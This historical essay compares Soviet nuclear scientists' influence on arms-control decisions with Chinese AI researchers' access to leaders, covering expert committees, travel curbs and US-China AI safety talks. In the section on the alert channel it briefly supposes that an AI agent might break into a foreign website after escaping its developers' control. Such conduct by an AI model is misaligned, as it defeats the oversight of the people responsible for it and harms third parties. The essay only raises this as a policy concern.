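Most accounts of these attempts come from the scientists who made them or from their friends, and the accounts do not always match. Von Hippel heard the famous reply about the American seismometers, "Sorry boss", from Velikhov himself. But in 1997 Velikhov told Spencer that Politburo members had wanted more discussion and study, and that when the others had left, Gorbachev told him, "Okay, you follow the discussion." Velikhov took this as freedom to carry on. He added that he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev and Akhromeyev before he raised it in Copenhagen in 1985. In this version nobody presents Gorbachev with a fait accompli, and Gorbachev deserves more of the credit. The Central Committee's resolution approving the stations fits this version better than it fits the "Sorry boss" joke.

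Velikhov's recollections also sometimes favored him. He told Spencer that linking the treaty on medium-range missiles to SDI had been a mistake that wasted half a year. When she asked whether he had urged Gorbachev to ignore SDI, he said no, promised to explain, and talked instead about the Soviet shield proposed in the 1970s. He did not mention that he had argued against Sakharov at the forum of February 1987. He also said he had helped persuade the Central Committee to bring Sakharov back from Gorky. He may well have tried, but the officials who recommended the release in December 1986 wrote about its political drawbacks and the KGB's precautions.

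Some errors are merely careless. Velikhov said he had never worked with a group of advisers that included Sagdeev and Kokoshin, who were his deputies. He also wrongly said that von Hippel went on the trip to the Krasnoyarsk radar. Von Hippel corrected both statements in footnotes to the interview, but in another footnote he dated Gorbachev's test moratorium to 1983, two years too early.

Podvig found that former Soviet officials usually say they saw the limits of SDI very early but admit that it seriously worried the leadership.

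Where historians can check the memoirs against archives, the main events are confirmed, but the scientists' role in them usually turns out to be smaller. The popular story of Velikhov and SDI, for example, omits the decision of July 1985. But the scientists were often more modest than their admirers. Sakharov claimed only that he had possibly helped with the 1963 treaty, and Velikhov admitted defeat over SDI. The worst exaggerations come from institutions and friends who retold the stories. The memoirs are least reliable about the people who refused the advice, because the 1962 conversations survive only in Sakharov's version.

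### A closed state that could act quickly

Matthew Evangelista offers the most developed theory of the scientists' successes. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), he argues that they depended on the structure of the Soviet state. Officials controlled who could reach the leader, so very few people could put a new idea to him. But once he accepted one, the same concentration of power let him carry it out. After 1989, reforms loosened the system, and scientists who favoured disarmament became freer to promote their policies but less able to get them adopted.

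Documents in Evangelista's notes show how limited the scientists' access to policymaking was. On 5 January 1960 Joseph Rotblat of the Pugwash conferences wrote to Moscow, proposing a meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disputes in the official test-ban talks. The president of the Academy of Sciences had to ask the Central Committee to approve a delegation. Its Secretariat, which ran the Party's daily business, took up the question on 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat wrote.

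There is also good evidence that the Soviet government could act quickly. Negotiators initialled a partial test ban treaty about three weeks after Khrushchev offered one, and American seismologists were at work in Kazakhstan six weeks after Velikhov signed their agreement. The United States was much easier to lobby, but Congress did not pass a law until six years after the House voted against testing.

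Soviet leaders could act quickly, but they could also reverse course. Khrushchev abandoned his nuclear test moratorium after six months, and Gorbachev ended his after eighteen. Scientists who won over a leader had to keep him persuaded, unless they could get the decision into a treaty.

A bigger problem for the theory is that Soviet leaders were often weaker than it requires. In 1962 Slavsky defeated Sakharov's appeal to Khrushchev by holding a test a few hours early. In 1985 Gorbachev's government approved a Soviet version of SDI, although he had heard the case against copying it. Podvig describes Soviet policy on SDI as the result of complex bargaining between the military, the defence industry and the political leaders. He adds that the leaders were not confident they could control the industry's programmes, and that they wanted limits on SDI partly to restrain their own ministries. If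 Podvig is right, a scientist who persuaded the leader still had to overcome most of his opponents.

Podvig's account gives some support to the theory's claim about the years after 1989. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to cancel a modernised anti-satellite system, hoping to strengthen its position in the arms talks. The industry fought off each attempt, and the system entered service in April 1991. Velikhov had a similar experience in the new parliament, where he hoped to work on army reform. He told Spencer that his years there were "not very fruitful" because Gorbachev gave control of military questions to others.

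Yet Velikhov denied that he lost his influence when the Soviet Union ended. He telephoned Yeltsin in 1991 and persuaded him to keep the Soviet Academy of Sciences as the Russian one, and Yeltsin put him on the Defence Council in about 1996. But his successes with Yeltsin mostly protected scientific institutions. A plan for US-Russian cooperation on missile defence, which he had backed at Camp David, came to nothing. He also found Yeltsin harder to reach as the people around the president closed ranks. This partly supports Evangelista's argument, since Velikhov kept his access but achieved little on arms control.

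The decline after 1989 may have had other causes, including the collapsing economy and Gorbachev's move towards the hardliners. The Soviet Union liberalised only once, so nobody can separate these causes by comparing Soviet transitions.

The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth, in the winter 2000–01 issue of *International Security*, object to the whole literature on ideas and the end of the Cold War, including Evangelista's work. They complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but written only a few simple accounts of the country's economic incentives. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford the Cold War, Gorbachev would have cut his forces whoever advised him, and the scientists supplied only the language he used to explain the cuts.

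Economic weakness is a strong reason to doubt that scientists caused the retreat as a whole, but it explains particular decisions less well. It does not explain why the government approved a broad response to SDI in July 1985 and a much narrower one two years later, when serious discussion of moving defence money to civilian uses had not yet begun.

Other readers have doubted that scientists mattered at all. Reviewing Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the book that grew out of the article, for Physics Today, one reviewer wrote that anyone who credits people like Sakharov or Rotblat with changing Soviet policy will "court an accusation of revisionism", but thought Evangelista made a powerful case. The book covers nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. Evangelista set out to include issues and periods in which scientists were absent or policy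 did not become more moderate, which is a better test than collecting successes. He concludes only that the activists and their foreign contacts "at times" played a crucial role, mainly by encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones. He drew on the Central Committee's archive, but also on a single 1992 interview with Velikhov, which the article's notes cite at least four times.

### Advice the leader could already use

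A simpler explanation is that leaders took advice when it helped them do what they already wanted. The table supports this up to a point. No scientist in these cases talked a leader out of something he was determined to do. Before the partial test ban, Khrushchev had been offering two or three inspections a year in the hope of a wider treaty. Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons a year before he untied part of the Reykjavik package, and he was already trying to draw the Americans into his moratorium when he let the seismologists in.

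The ABM Treaty is the least certain case. About six months after the Moscow meeting of December 1967, the government agreed to negotiate. No earlier document shows that the leaders had made up their minds, so this is the case where scientists are most likely to have changed a leader's aims. But the leaders had approved the meeting, which suggests they were already interested.

Scientists' advice could be rejected even when it fit the leader's aims. The leadership turned down Velikhov's plan to show the Sary Shagan lasers to Americans, although it would have helped Gorbachev's campaign against SDI. Khrushchev would have given up almost nothing by cancelling the duplicate test of 1962, but the minister who made the decision wanted the test.

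The claim that leaders took advice when it matched what they already wanted can be circular, because historians often infer what a leader wanted from what he did. The claim explains anything only where evidence of the wish is older than the advice, as it is for Khrushchev's test ban and Gorbachev's cuts.

If this explanation is broadly right, the scientists' influence was real but narrower than most admirers suppose. They could affect the timing of a decision. By Sakharov's estimate of the harm, bringing the 1963 ban forward by three months would have spared almost 160,000 people, if the powers would otherwise have kept testing at the average rate of the previous five years. Scientists could also affect which of several acceptable solutions a leader chose. Khrushchev wanted a treaty without inspectors, and he could accept a ban limited to three environments.

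They could give a leader arguments to use against his own officials, too, as Sakharov's speech of February 1987 probably did for Gorbachev.

Scholars of American politics use the term "policy entrepreneur" for someone who keeps a proposal ready until the politics change, and Evangelista applies the idea to the Soviet Union. The term fits the Committee of Soviet Scientists well because its case for countermeasures was ready when Reykjavik gave the government a reason to adopt them. If the committee had waited until 1986 to start its study, only the weapons ministries would have had finished plans.

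The scientists' 1954 warning is the best example of how they shaped a leader's aims, though Khrushchev's views had other sources too. This kind of influence is slow and leaves few traces, so a table of requests and answers leaves out most of it.

### Technical authority

Physicists might expect to win technical arguments but lose political ones. In 1961 Khrushchev told Sakharov that politics should be left to specialists. According to the reviewer in Physics Today, officials in both countries dismissed scientists who campaigned against the arms race as "amateurs". On this view, Sakharov would have done better to keep to technical questions, such as the yields and weights of weapons.

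In 1962 Sakharov kept to technical arguments, at least with Slavsky. He lost anyway, because physics could not settle how much proof the military was entitled to, and the ministry, whose job was to satisfy the military, had the authority to decide. Sakharov cared about the test because he feared fallout, and Slavsky must have known it, so even this argument did not seem purely technical to the minister.

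The leadership accepted technical advice when it had asked for it, as it did on the weight of Korolev's warhead and on Chelomei's plan for a Soviet shield. The government had also asked Velikhov about SDI, but his commission's forecast that beam weapons were many years away did not rule out a research programme, and the ministries turned the question into whether to pursue one.

Political arguments sometimes succeeded. The 1963 test-ban proposal worked because it avoided a diplomatic obstacle, and both sides already knew the physics of fallout and seismic waves. Evangelista notes that the scientists and their foreign allies also influenced policy on tanks and troops, where physicists had no special knowledge. Kokoshin, who led that effort in Moscow, was not a physicist.

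The physicists' expertise seems to have helped them reach leaders more than it helped get their advice accepted. Sakharov could telephone the head of the government about a warhead because he designed warheads. Their expertise also limited the subjects on which leaders would listen to them, and it helped Sakharov much less once he had no clearance.

### Sakharov's two chairs

In 1962 Sakharov concluded that he could not be both a trusted designer and a critic. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People in a declining organisation can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Exit removes critics, often the best ones first. Loyalty keeps some of them longer, and their objections carry more weight if the organisation believes they might leave.

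Sakharov threatened to resign in September 1962. Slavsky's reply that nobody was holding him by the throat shows how little leverage the threat gave him. Ten years earlier, the physicists who wrote to Beria had been hard to replace, and the Soviet Union did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. By 1962 the main inventions were finished, and a second laboratory could build much the same warhead. Sakharov stayed, which must have made any later threat less believable.

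Hirschman also described how people can become trapped in a harmful organisation. Unlike a customer who leaves a bad shop, someone who leaves a government that is endangering the world still has to live with the danger, and so may stay on to prevent something worse. This reason grows stronger as the organisation gets worse, so it can justify staying indefinitely. Sakharov gave almost exactly this reason for remaining at the Installation. In the six years after the duplicate test, he got one proposal on nuclear weapons to a receptive leadership, the partial test ban, and that was in the first year. His next serious attempt was the 1967 letter, which was ignored.

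The political scientist Brian Barry, in a 1974 review of Hirschman's book, argued that leaving and speaking up are separate choices, since a person can speak up or stay silent from either inside or outside. Barry's view fits the physicists better than Hirschman's. Khariton stayed and kept his objections private. Kapitsa left the bomb project early and went on writing to leaders for decades. Sakharov spoke from inside until 1968 and from outside afterwards. Hirschman had also thought mainly of firms and associations that people can leave freely, whereas the Soviet state decided who left secret work. It removed Sakharov after he circulated *Reflections*, though he had known that this might happen.

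Sakharov's exclusion ended his influence on Soviet weapons policy for almost two decades, but it also gave him readers all over the world, and that reputation was why his speech of February 1987 mattered. Leaving had a similar effect in East Germany, where people who left the country encouraged others to protest. In 1993, after East Germany's collapse, Hirschman revised his view that leaving drains the opposition.

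Velikhov instead "tried to work inside the system," as he told Spencer. His position let him do things that no dissident could, including some for Sakharov. When the leadership refused to let Sakharov travel abroad, Velikhov told Gorbachev that this was a big mistake. Gorbachev appointed a commission that included Velikhov, Khariton and a KGB official. It recommended letting Sakharov go, and in late 1988 he visited the United States for the first time. This is Velikhov's own account, but it is plausible.

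Velikhov gave up some candour for his access, as at the press conference of December 1985. He also thought that isolation had damaged Sakharov's judgement and left him too trusting of the American right. Sakharov might have replied that an adviser who depends on the leader's goodwill cannot judge freely either. Velikhov did manage to combine two roles, but he never campaigned in public against Gorbachev's decisions, and Sakharov could not have accepted that condition.

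### Foreign contacts without a protector

Russian physicists can now go to prison for the kind of foreign contacts that Velikhov and Artsimovich had. On 5 May 2026 a Novosibirsk court convicted two researchers on hypersonic flight, Valery Zvegintsev, aged 82, and his co-author Vladislav Galkin, of treason and sentenced each to 12 and a half years. Both deny the charge. The evidence is secret, but the case may rest on an article about gas dynamics in an Iranian journal, according to the newspaper Kommersant. On 29 October it reported that an appeal court had begun to hear the case, ordered a medical examination of Galkin and adjourned without a new date. Two of Zvegintsev's colleagues, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, received 14 and 15 years in 2024. The Insider's *"Hypersonics case" becomes Russia's largest treason case against scientists* (2026) counts 11 defendants since 2015, two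 of whom died before any verdict. In July The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) reported another arrest. The men's supporters say that the security services had cleared their papers and conference trips in advance, according to Reuters' *Two more Russian hypersonic scientists are convicted of treason*. Ivan Pavlov, a defence lawyer, told the Russian publication T-invariant that after Vladimir Putin boasted about hypersonic weapons, investigators listed old international projects and judged them by new standards. Pavlov is a critic of the security services, and outsiders cannot check the charges, but his explanation fits the supporters' account. Soviet leaders wanted the earlier contacts. Millionshchikov had permission "from the top" to meet Americans in 1967, and Gorbachev personally approved some of Velikhov's visitors in the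 1980s. An official clearance carries no such commitment, and it did not protect the Novosibirsk defendants when the state changed its view of their work. Their colleagues wrote in a 2023 open letter, quoted by The Insider, that "any article or presentation could become grounds for charges of treason". The defendants were not trying to change policy, so a scientist can now run this risk without offering the government any advice.

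## What the Soviet cases suggest about researchers in Chinese AI institutions

China's weapons scientists were advising their leader on SDI at the same time as Velikhov was advising his, but they gave very different advice. On 3 March 1986 four of them wrote a private letter to China's leader, Deng Xiaoping. Wang Ganchang was a nuclear physicist who had worked on the first Chinese bombs, Wang Daheng was an expert in optics, and Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun had helped China launch and track its satellites. They urged Deng to keep up with other countries' new high-technology programmes, including SDI and Eureka, a West European research scheme. According to RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009), they also warned that decades of concentration on weapons had crippled civilian science. Deng wrote on the letter, "Action must be taken on this now."

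According to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*, the government launched the project that November, and it covered seven fields, from biology to new energy. It became known as the 863 Program, after the year and month of the letter.

Velikhov failed in 1985 to stop his government from copying SDI. The four Chinese scientists succeeded within months because their request was much easier to grant. Velikhov wanted powerful ministries to give up projects, whereas the four wanted the state to fund new ones, and few officials had a reason to object. They did not contradict him about the physics, since they were not asking for a shield in space. They had more reason than he did to worry about an American shield, because China had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, and a shield too limited to worry the Soviet Union might have stopped them all.

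Deng was also ready to agree. His premier, Zhao Ziyang, had been telling officials since 1983 to study the "new technological revolution", and the four scientists used the same phrase. The letter probably had more effect on the programme's timing and shape than on whether it happened at all. In the usual Chinese account, Wang Daheng gave the letter to Deng's son-in-law, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so no ministry could delay it.

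A month later Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, two leading designers of China's nuclear weapons, sent the leadership another proposal. They argued that the Americans and the Soviets had tested so much that they could soon accept a ban, which would leave Chinese weapons permanently behind. They wanted China to test faster while it could. Sakharov had made almost the reverse argument in 1958, when he told his ministry how to manage without tests. China went on testing until 1996 and signed the comprehensive test ban that year, much as the two designers had planned.

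### Arms control inside the weapons institute

Hu Side, a younger designer who had helped prepare the proposal on testing, also wanted to understand arms control. He and Du Xiangwan were deputy directors of the Beijing institute that does theoretical work for the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, China's equivalent of Los Alamos. In 1986 Hu and some colleagues attended a summer school on disarmament in Tuscany, where Frank von Hippel was lecturing. Hu spoke little English, and von Hippel supposes that the Chinese participants mostly sat and listened.

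They then invited the school to hold its 1988 meeting in Beijing, which von Hippel and Kurokawa describe in their interview. Eight foreigners lectured, including von Hippel and Richard Garwin, and the co-sponsor was a large think tank associated with China's intelligence ministry. At the end, Hu and Du told von Hippel that they wanted such meetings every two years but had no money for them. He drafted a proposal to the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, which paid for the seminars for about 20 years. The seminars grew to about 100 foreign and 200 Chinese participants.

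Hu and Du also started an arms control research programme at their institute, with official approval. Unlike Sakharov, who had lost his clearance, they went on to run China's weapons programme. By 1993 Hu headed the Academy of Engineering Physics, and Du was his deputy.

Their programme was less secure than their careers. Du had supervised the doctorate of Li Bin, who spent some time at Princeton and came home to run the arms-control group. By then Hu and Du had moved on, and Li quit. An American fund supported him as an independent analyst for two years, until Tsinghua University recruited him to start the first arms-control programme at a Chinese university. Contact with American weapons laboratories virtually ended in 1999, after a US House committee accused China of stealing a warhead design from them. Von Hippel says that much of the evidence was later discredited, but the laboratories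 did not resume much contact.

It is hard to show that any of this changed Chinese nuclear policy. The seminars trained people who could discuss arms control with foreigners, and China signed the test ban while Hu was one of its most senior weapons scientists. But he had also helped argue for finishing the tests first, so his knowledge of arms control may have served both the testing program and the treaty.

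### How AI researchers reach the leadership

Chinese leaders now regularly ask scientists to teach them about AI. The Politburo, the Party's top body, holds "collective study sessions", which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes as two-hour meetings on a subject that the general secretary, Xi Jinping, considers a priority. An outside academic or a government expert leads the discussion. Zheng Nanning, a pattern recognition specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture on 25 April 2025. He also "put forth suggestions for work", according to the official report, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

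The public does not know what Zheng suggested. As DigiChina's *Forum* notes, the fullest public account is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, and it mostly covers what Xi said. Xi called for Chinese self-reliance, a focus on practical applications, and systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. It is unclear whether Zheng proposed any of this. The session was the Politburo's second on AI, after one in 2018 at which the computer scientist Gao Wen lectured.

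Such invitations have become more common. According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026), about a quarter of this Politburo's study sessions have dealt with technology, compared with around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023. The January 2026 session, on fusion, quantum computing and similar subjects, was the 24th, so about six have dealt with technology. China Daily's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, held its own study session on AI in February, at which the premier, Li Qiang, called for breakthroughs and wide adoption.

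Chinese leaders also invite the heads of private firms to meetings. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, attended one in January 2025 at which Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on his annual report to parliament. Unlike any Soviet weapons designer, Liang owns the laboratory he speaks for.

Below the top leaders, scientists sit on committees that draft principles and standards. In 2019 the science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a public-policy scholar at Tsinghua. Its members included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who works on brain-inspired AI and its ethics. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, draws on universities, institutes and companies. In September 2025 it published the second edition of its framework for AI safety, which treats the loss of human control over AI as a risk to manage. This slow,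 technical work resembles what Soviet designers did best, which was to get their views into a draft before an official signed it.

Two bodies connect Chinese AI researchers with their foreign counterparts. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state think tanks, and has so far mainly represented them to foreigners. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to the Pugwash conferences, bringing together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and the Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants asked governments to require developers of the most powerful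 systems to test them, and have outsiders test them, before release. They also wanted developers to tell the government when a system reached a dangerous level of ability.

Researchers are sometimes blunt in public as well. Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a state-organised conference in the Chinese town of Wuzhen that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, mainly because it would take people's jobs. But neither man was attacking a government decision.

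### How far one recommendation went

The easiest recommendation to trace is that people must keep control of AI. In September 2021 Xue's committee published ethical norms requiring that people be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control. The Chinese government repeated the last phrase in October 2023 in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles addressed to other countries. On 19 November 2026 Xi told President Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The phrase had spread from an expert committee to the head of the Party in about five years. This does not show that a scientist persuaded anybody, because the science ministry had appointed the committee, and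 officials may have written the phrase or at least approved it.

Zeng applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in his speech to the Security Council, saying that humans must always make the final decision to use them. Xi and President Biden agreed on this in November 2024. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue." In 2026 Trump and Xi went beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the American treasury secretary's statement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. "Involved" is weaker than "control", and the Chinese report of the meeting includes only Xi's general remark.

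Shanahan's claim resembles those that American physicists made about the ABM Treaty, and it deserves the same caution because he took part in the discussions he credits. The American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, so the idea was not new in 2024. China gave up little by accepting it, since no Chinese commander, as far as outsiders know, wanted to hand nuclear launches to a machine. The unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials see that agreement was safe, roughly as the physicists' 1963 proposal did for Khrushchev.

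The requests made at Shanghai in 2025 would place a much heavier burden on companies, which would have to delay releases, admit outside testers and report bad news to the state. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the autumn of 2026, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. If he is right, China had not yet fully adopted even the reporting part. Soviet scientists had the same difficulty whenever their advice threatened a ministry's interests.

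### Passports, money and speech

China has begun to treat its AI researchers more like nuclear scientists. The restrictions started with one company and now apply to families:

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff begin handing in their passports, soon after the company's R1 model becomes famous |
| April 2026 | Officials order the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-born AI firm, and stop Manus's founders from leaving China |
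| May 2026 | Bloomberg reports that staff on advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need approval to go abroad |
| July 2026 | Rules on outbound investment limit the sending of technical staff to other countries |
| September 2026 | New rules allow exit bans on people judged to endanger industrial or technological security, and some AI and chip executives' spouses and children need approval to travel |

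Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, points out that passport controls on academics, public employees and managers of state firms are years old but now extend to private companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that researchers surrender their passports to their employers, on the grounds that their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. No court reviews the decision, and researchers cannot easily tell whom to appeal to because employers sometimes call it company policy and sometimes government guidance.

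The July rules appear in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, and the exit bans in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The evidence for the controls on families is weaker, because Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* quotes anonymous Bloomberg sources who did not know how many people were affected. They said the government plans to add names over time.

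The government has reasons beyond fear of dissent for restricting travel. Its officials worry that foreign companies will buy Chinese technology, as Meta tried to do, and, according to press reports, that the United States might detain Chinese executives as bargaining chips. Whatever the motive, the scientists who work on the most advanced models, and so have the most to tell foreigners about safety, are the least able to attend meetings abroad. Meetings inside China are now easier to arrange. The International Dialogues met in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025.

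The state can also restrict the companies' funding. In April 2026 the main economic planning agency and other departments told several leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, to refuse American investment without government clearance. A founder who annoyed the government could therefore lose his next round of funding, and his employees could lose their jobs.

Chinese scientists can publish technical results quite freely, but criticizing the leadership is riskier. China produces 23.2 per cent of the world's AI publications, according to Stanford University figures quoted by The Next Web, and DeepSeek described its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. In 2024 Zhu Hengpeng, a senior economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, disappeared from public view. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had detained him over remarks about Xi's economic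 management in a private chat group. He was not an AI researcher, and no comparable case is publicly known among scientists who have warned about AI. Those scientists have little reason to criticize the leadership, since the government agrees with them in general terms that AI is dangerous.

### The dialogue with the United States

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Their trade negotiators discussed AI in September as part of consultations on the economy and trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence"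 instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

No Chinese scientist is publicly known to have taken part in the US-China AI negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks for the American side most often. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would require specialists, but a week later officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

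Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutions. On the Chinese side, they could come from members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, though neither government has announced this. The staff would have to judge, for example, whether an AI agent that broke into a foreign website had escaped its developers' control or was working for somebody. Officials could not judge this without help from people who know the systems.

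Scientists have been more involved in the unofficial talks. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, took part in several such discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and found "a sense of shared vulnerability". Shanahan noticed that Chinese participants had become more eager to talk even though they thought China was behind. American officials still worry about cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese officials worry about the stability of the regime and making their own chips. Scott Kennedy, who runs such talks for a Washington think tank, warned that they need government support and cannot replace it. Some participants find the Trump administration less interested than its predecessors.

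The unofficial talks are a poor guide to what Chinese scientists tell their own government. All the participants who described them to KPBS were American, and nobody outside China knows whether the Chinese scientists who attend them report to anyone.

### Influence and official messaging

Some observers think that Chinese specialists have real influence on AI policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traced how China made its early rules on algorithms and generated content, and found that scholars and company experts had shaped the ideas before regulators wrote them down. The leaders' interest in lectures supports this view, as does the fact that a national framework mentioned loss of control as a risk after scientists had raised it. Like Velikhov's committee before Reykjavik, the standards experts could supply wording as soon as officials wanted it.

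Others treat the public record mainly as messaging. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how provincial leaders hurried to declare agreement with Xi after the April 2025 session. On this reading, the lecturer is there to give authority to a line the Party has already chosen. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) takes the middle position that the sessions can signal which issues the leadership considers important. A signal from the leaders to the provinces is useful evidence of policy but weak evidence of who influenced the leaders.

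Both views may be right about different people, or about the same person. Velikhov's public statements differed from his private advice, which historians know partly from Kataev's papers. No such archive exists for Xi's Politburo, so for now the best public evidence would be a case in which the leaders adopted a Chinese scientist's recommendation that a ministry or a large company had opposed. Human control of AI is not such a case, because nobody opposed it.

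The Soviet comparison is most useful for showing how scientists depend on political permission. In both countries, leaders decide which subjects scientists may advise on, and foreign contacts are safe only while someone powerful wants them. Li Bin's departure from the weapons institute after his patrons moved on is a small Chinese example. The case of the Novosibirsk physicists, whose papers had official clearance, is a much harsher Russian one.

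The Soviet comparison is weaker on how scientists' work is organized. The Soviet bomb designers all worked for one ministry, while Chinese AI researchers work for many competing firms, universities and institutes, regulated by several departments. They have no single minister who could block them, as Slavsky could, but also none to whom they could take a proposal like Adamsky's. A researcher at one firm who called for restraint would be asking his employer to fall behind its rivals.

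Open publication also reduces how much foreigners must take on trust. Velikhov needed Gorbachev's consent before foreigners could point a detector at one Soviet warhead. Many Chinese companies release their models for anyone to download, so a laboratory in London or California can test them for dangerous abilities without Beijing's permission. It cannot test the models that companies keep private, which may matter most.

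Sakharov could also estimate how many people a nuclear test would harm. Chinese scientists who fear losing control of AI, like their Western colleagues, can describe what a system did in a test but cannot estimate how many people it will harm. Leaders who want to move quickly can therefore doubt that the danger exists, whereas Khrushchev conceded that fallout was dangerous.

China's travel rules may affect future advisers more than present ones. Sakharov could not emigrate, and he became a critic inside the country. A young Chinese engineer can still leave before becoming important enough to need approval to travel, and Bloomberg suggests that ambitious ones may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay. If the most independent engineers leave, the people who lecture the Politburo in twenty years will be those who accepted the government's terms.
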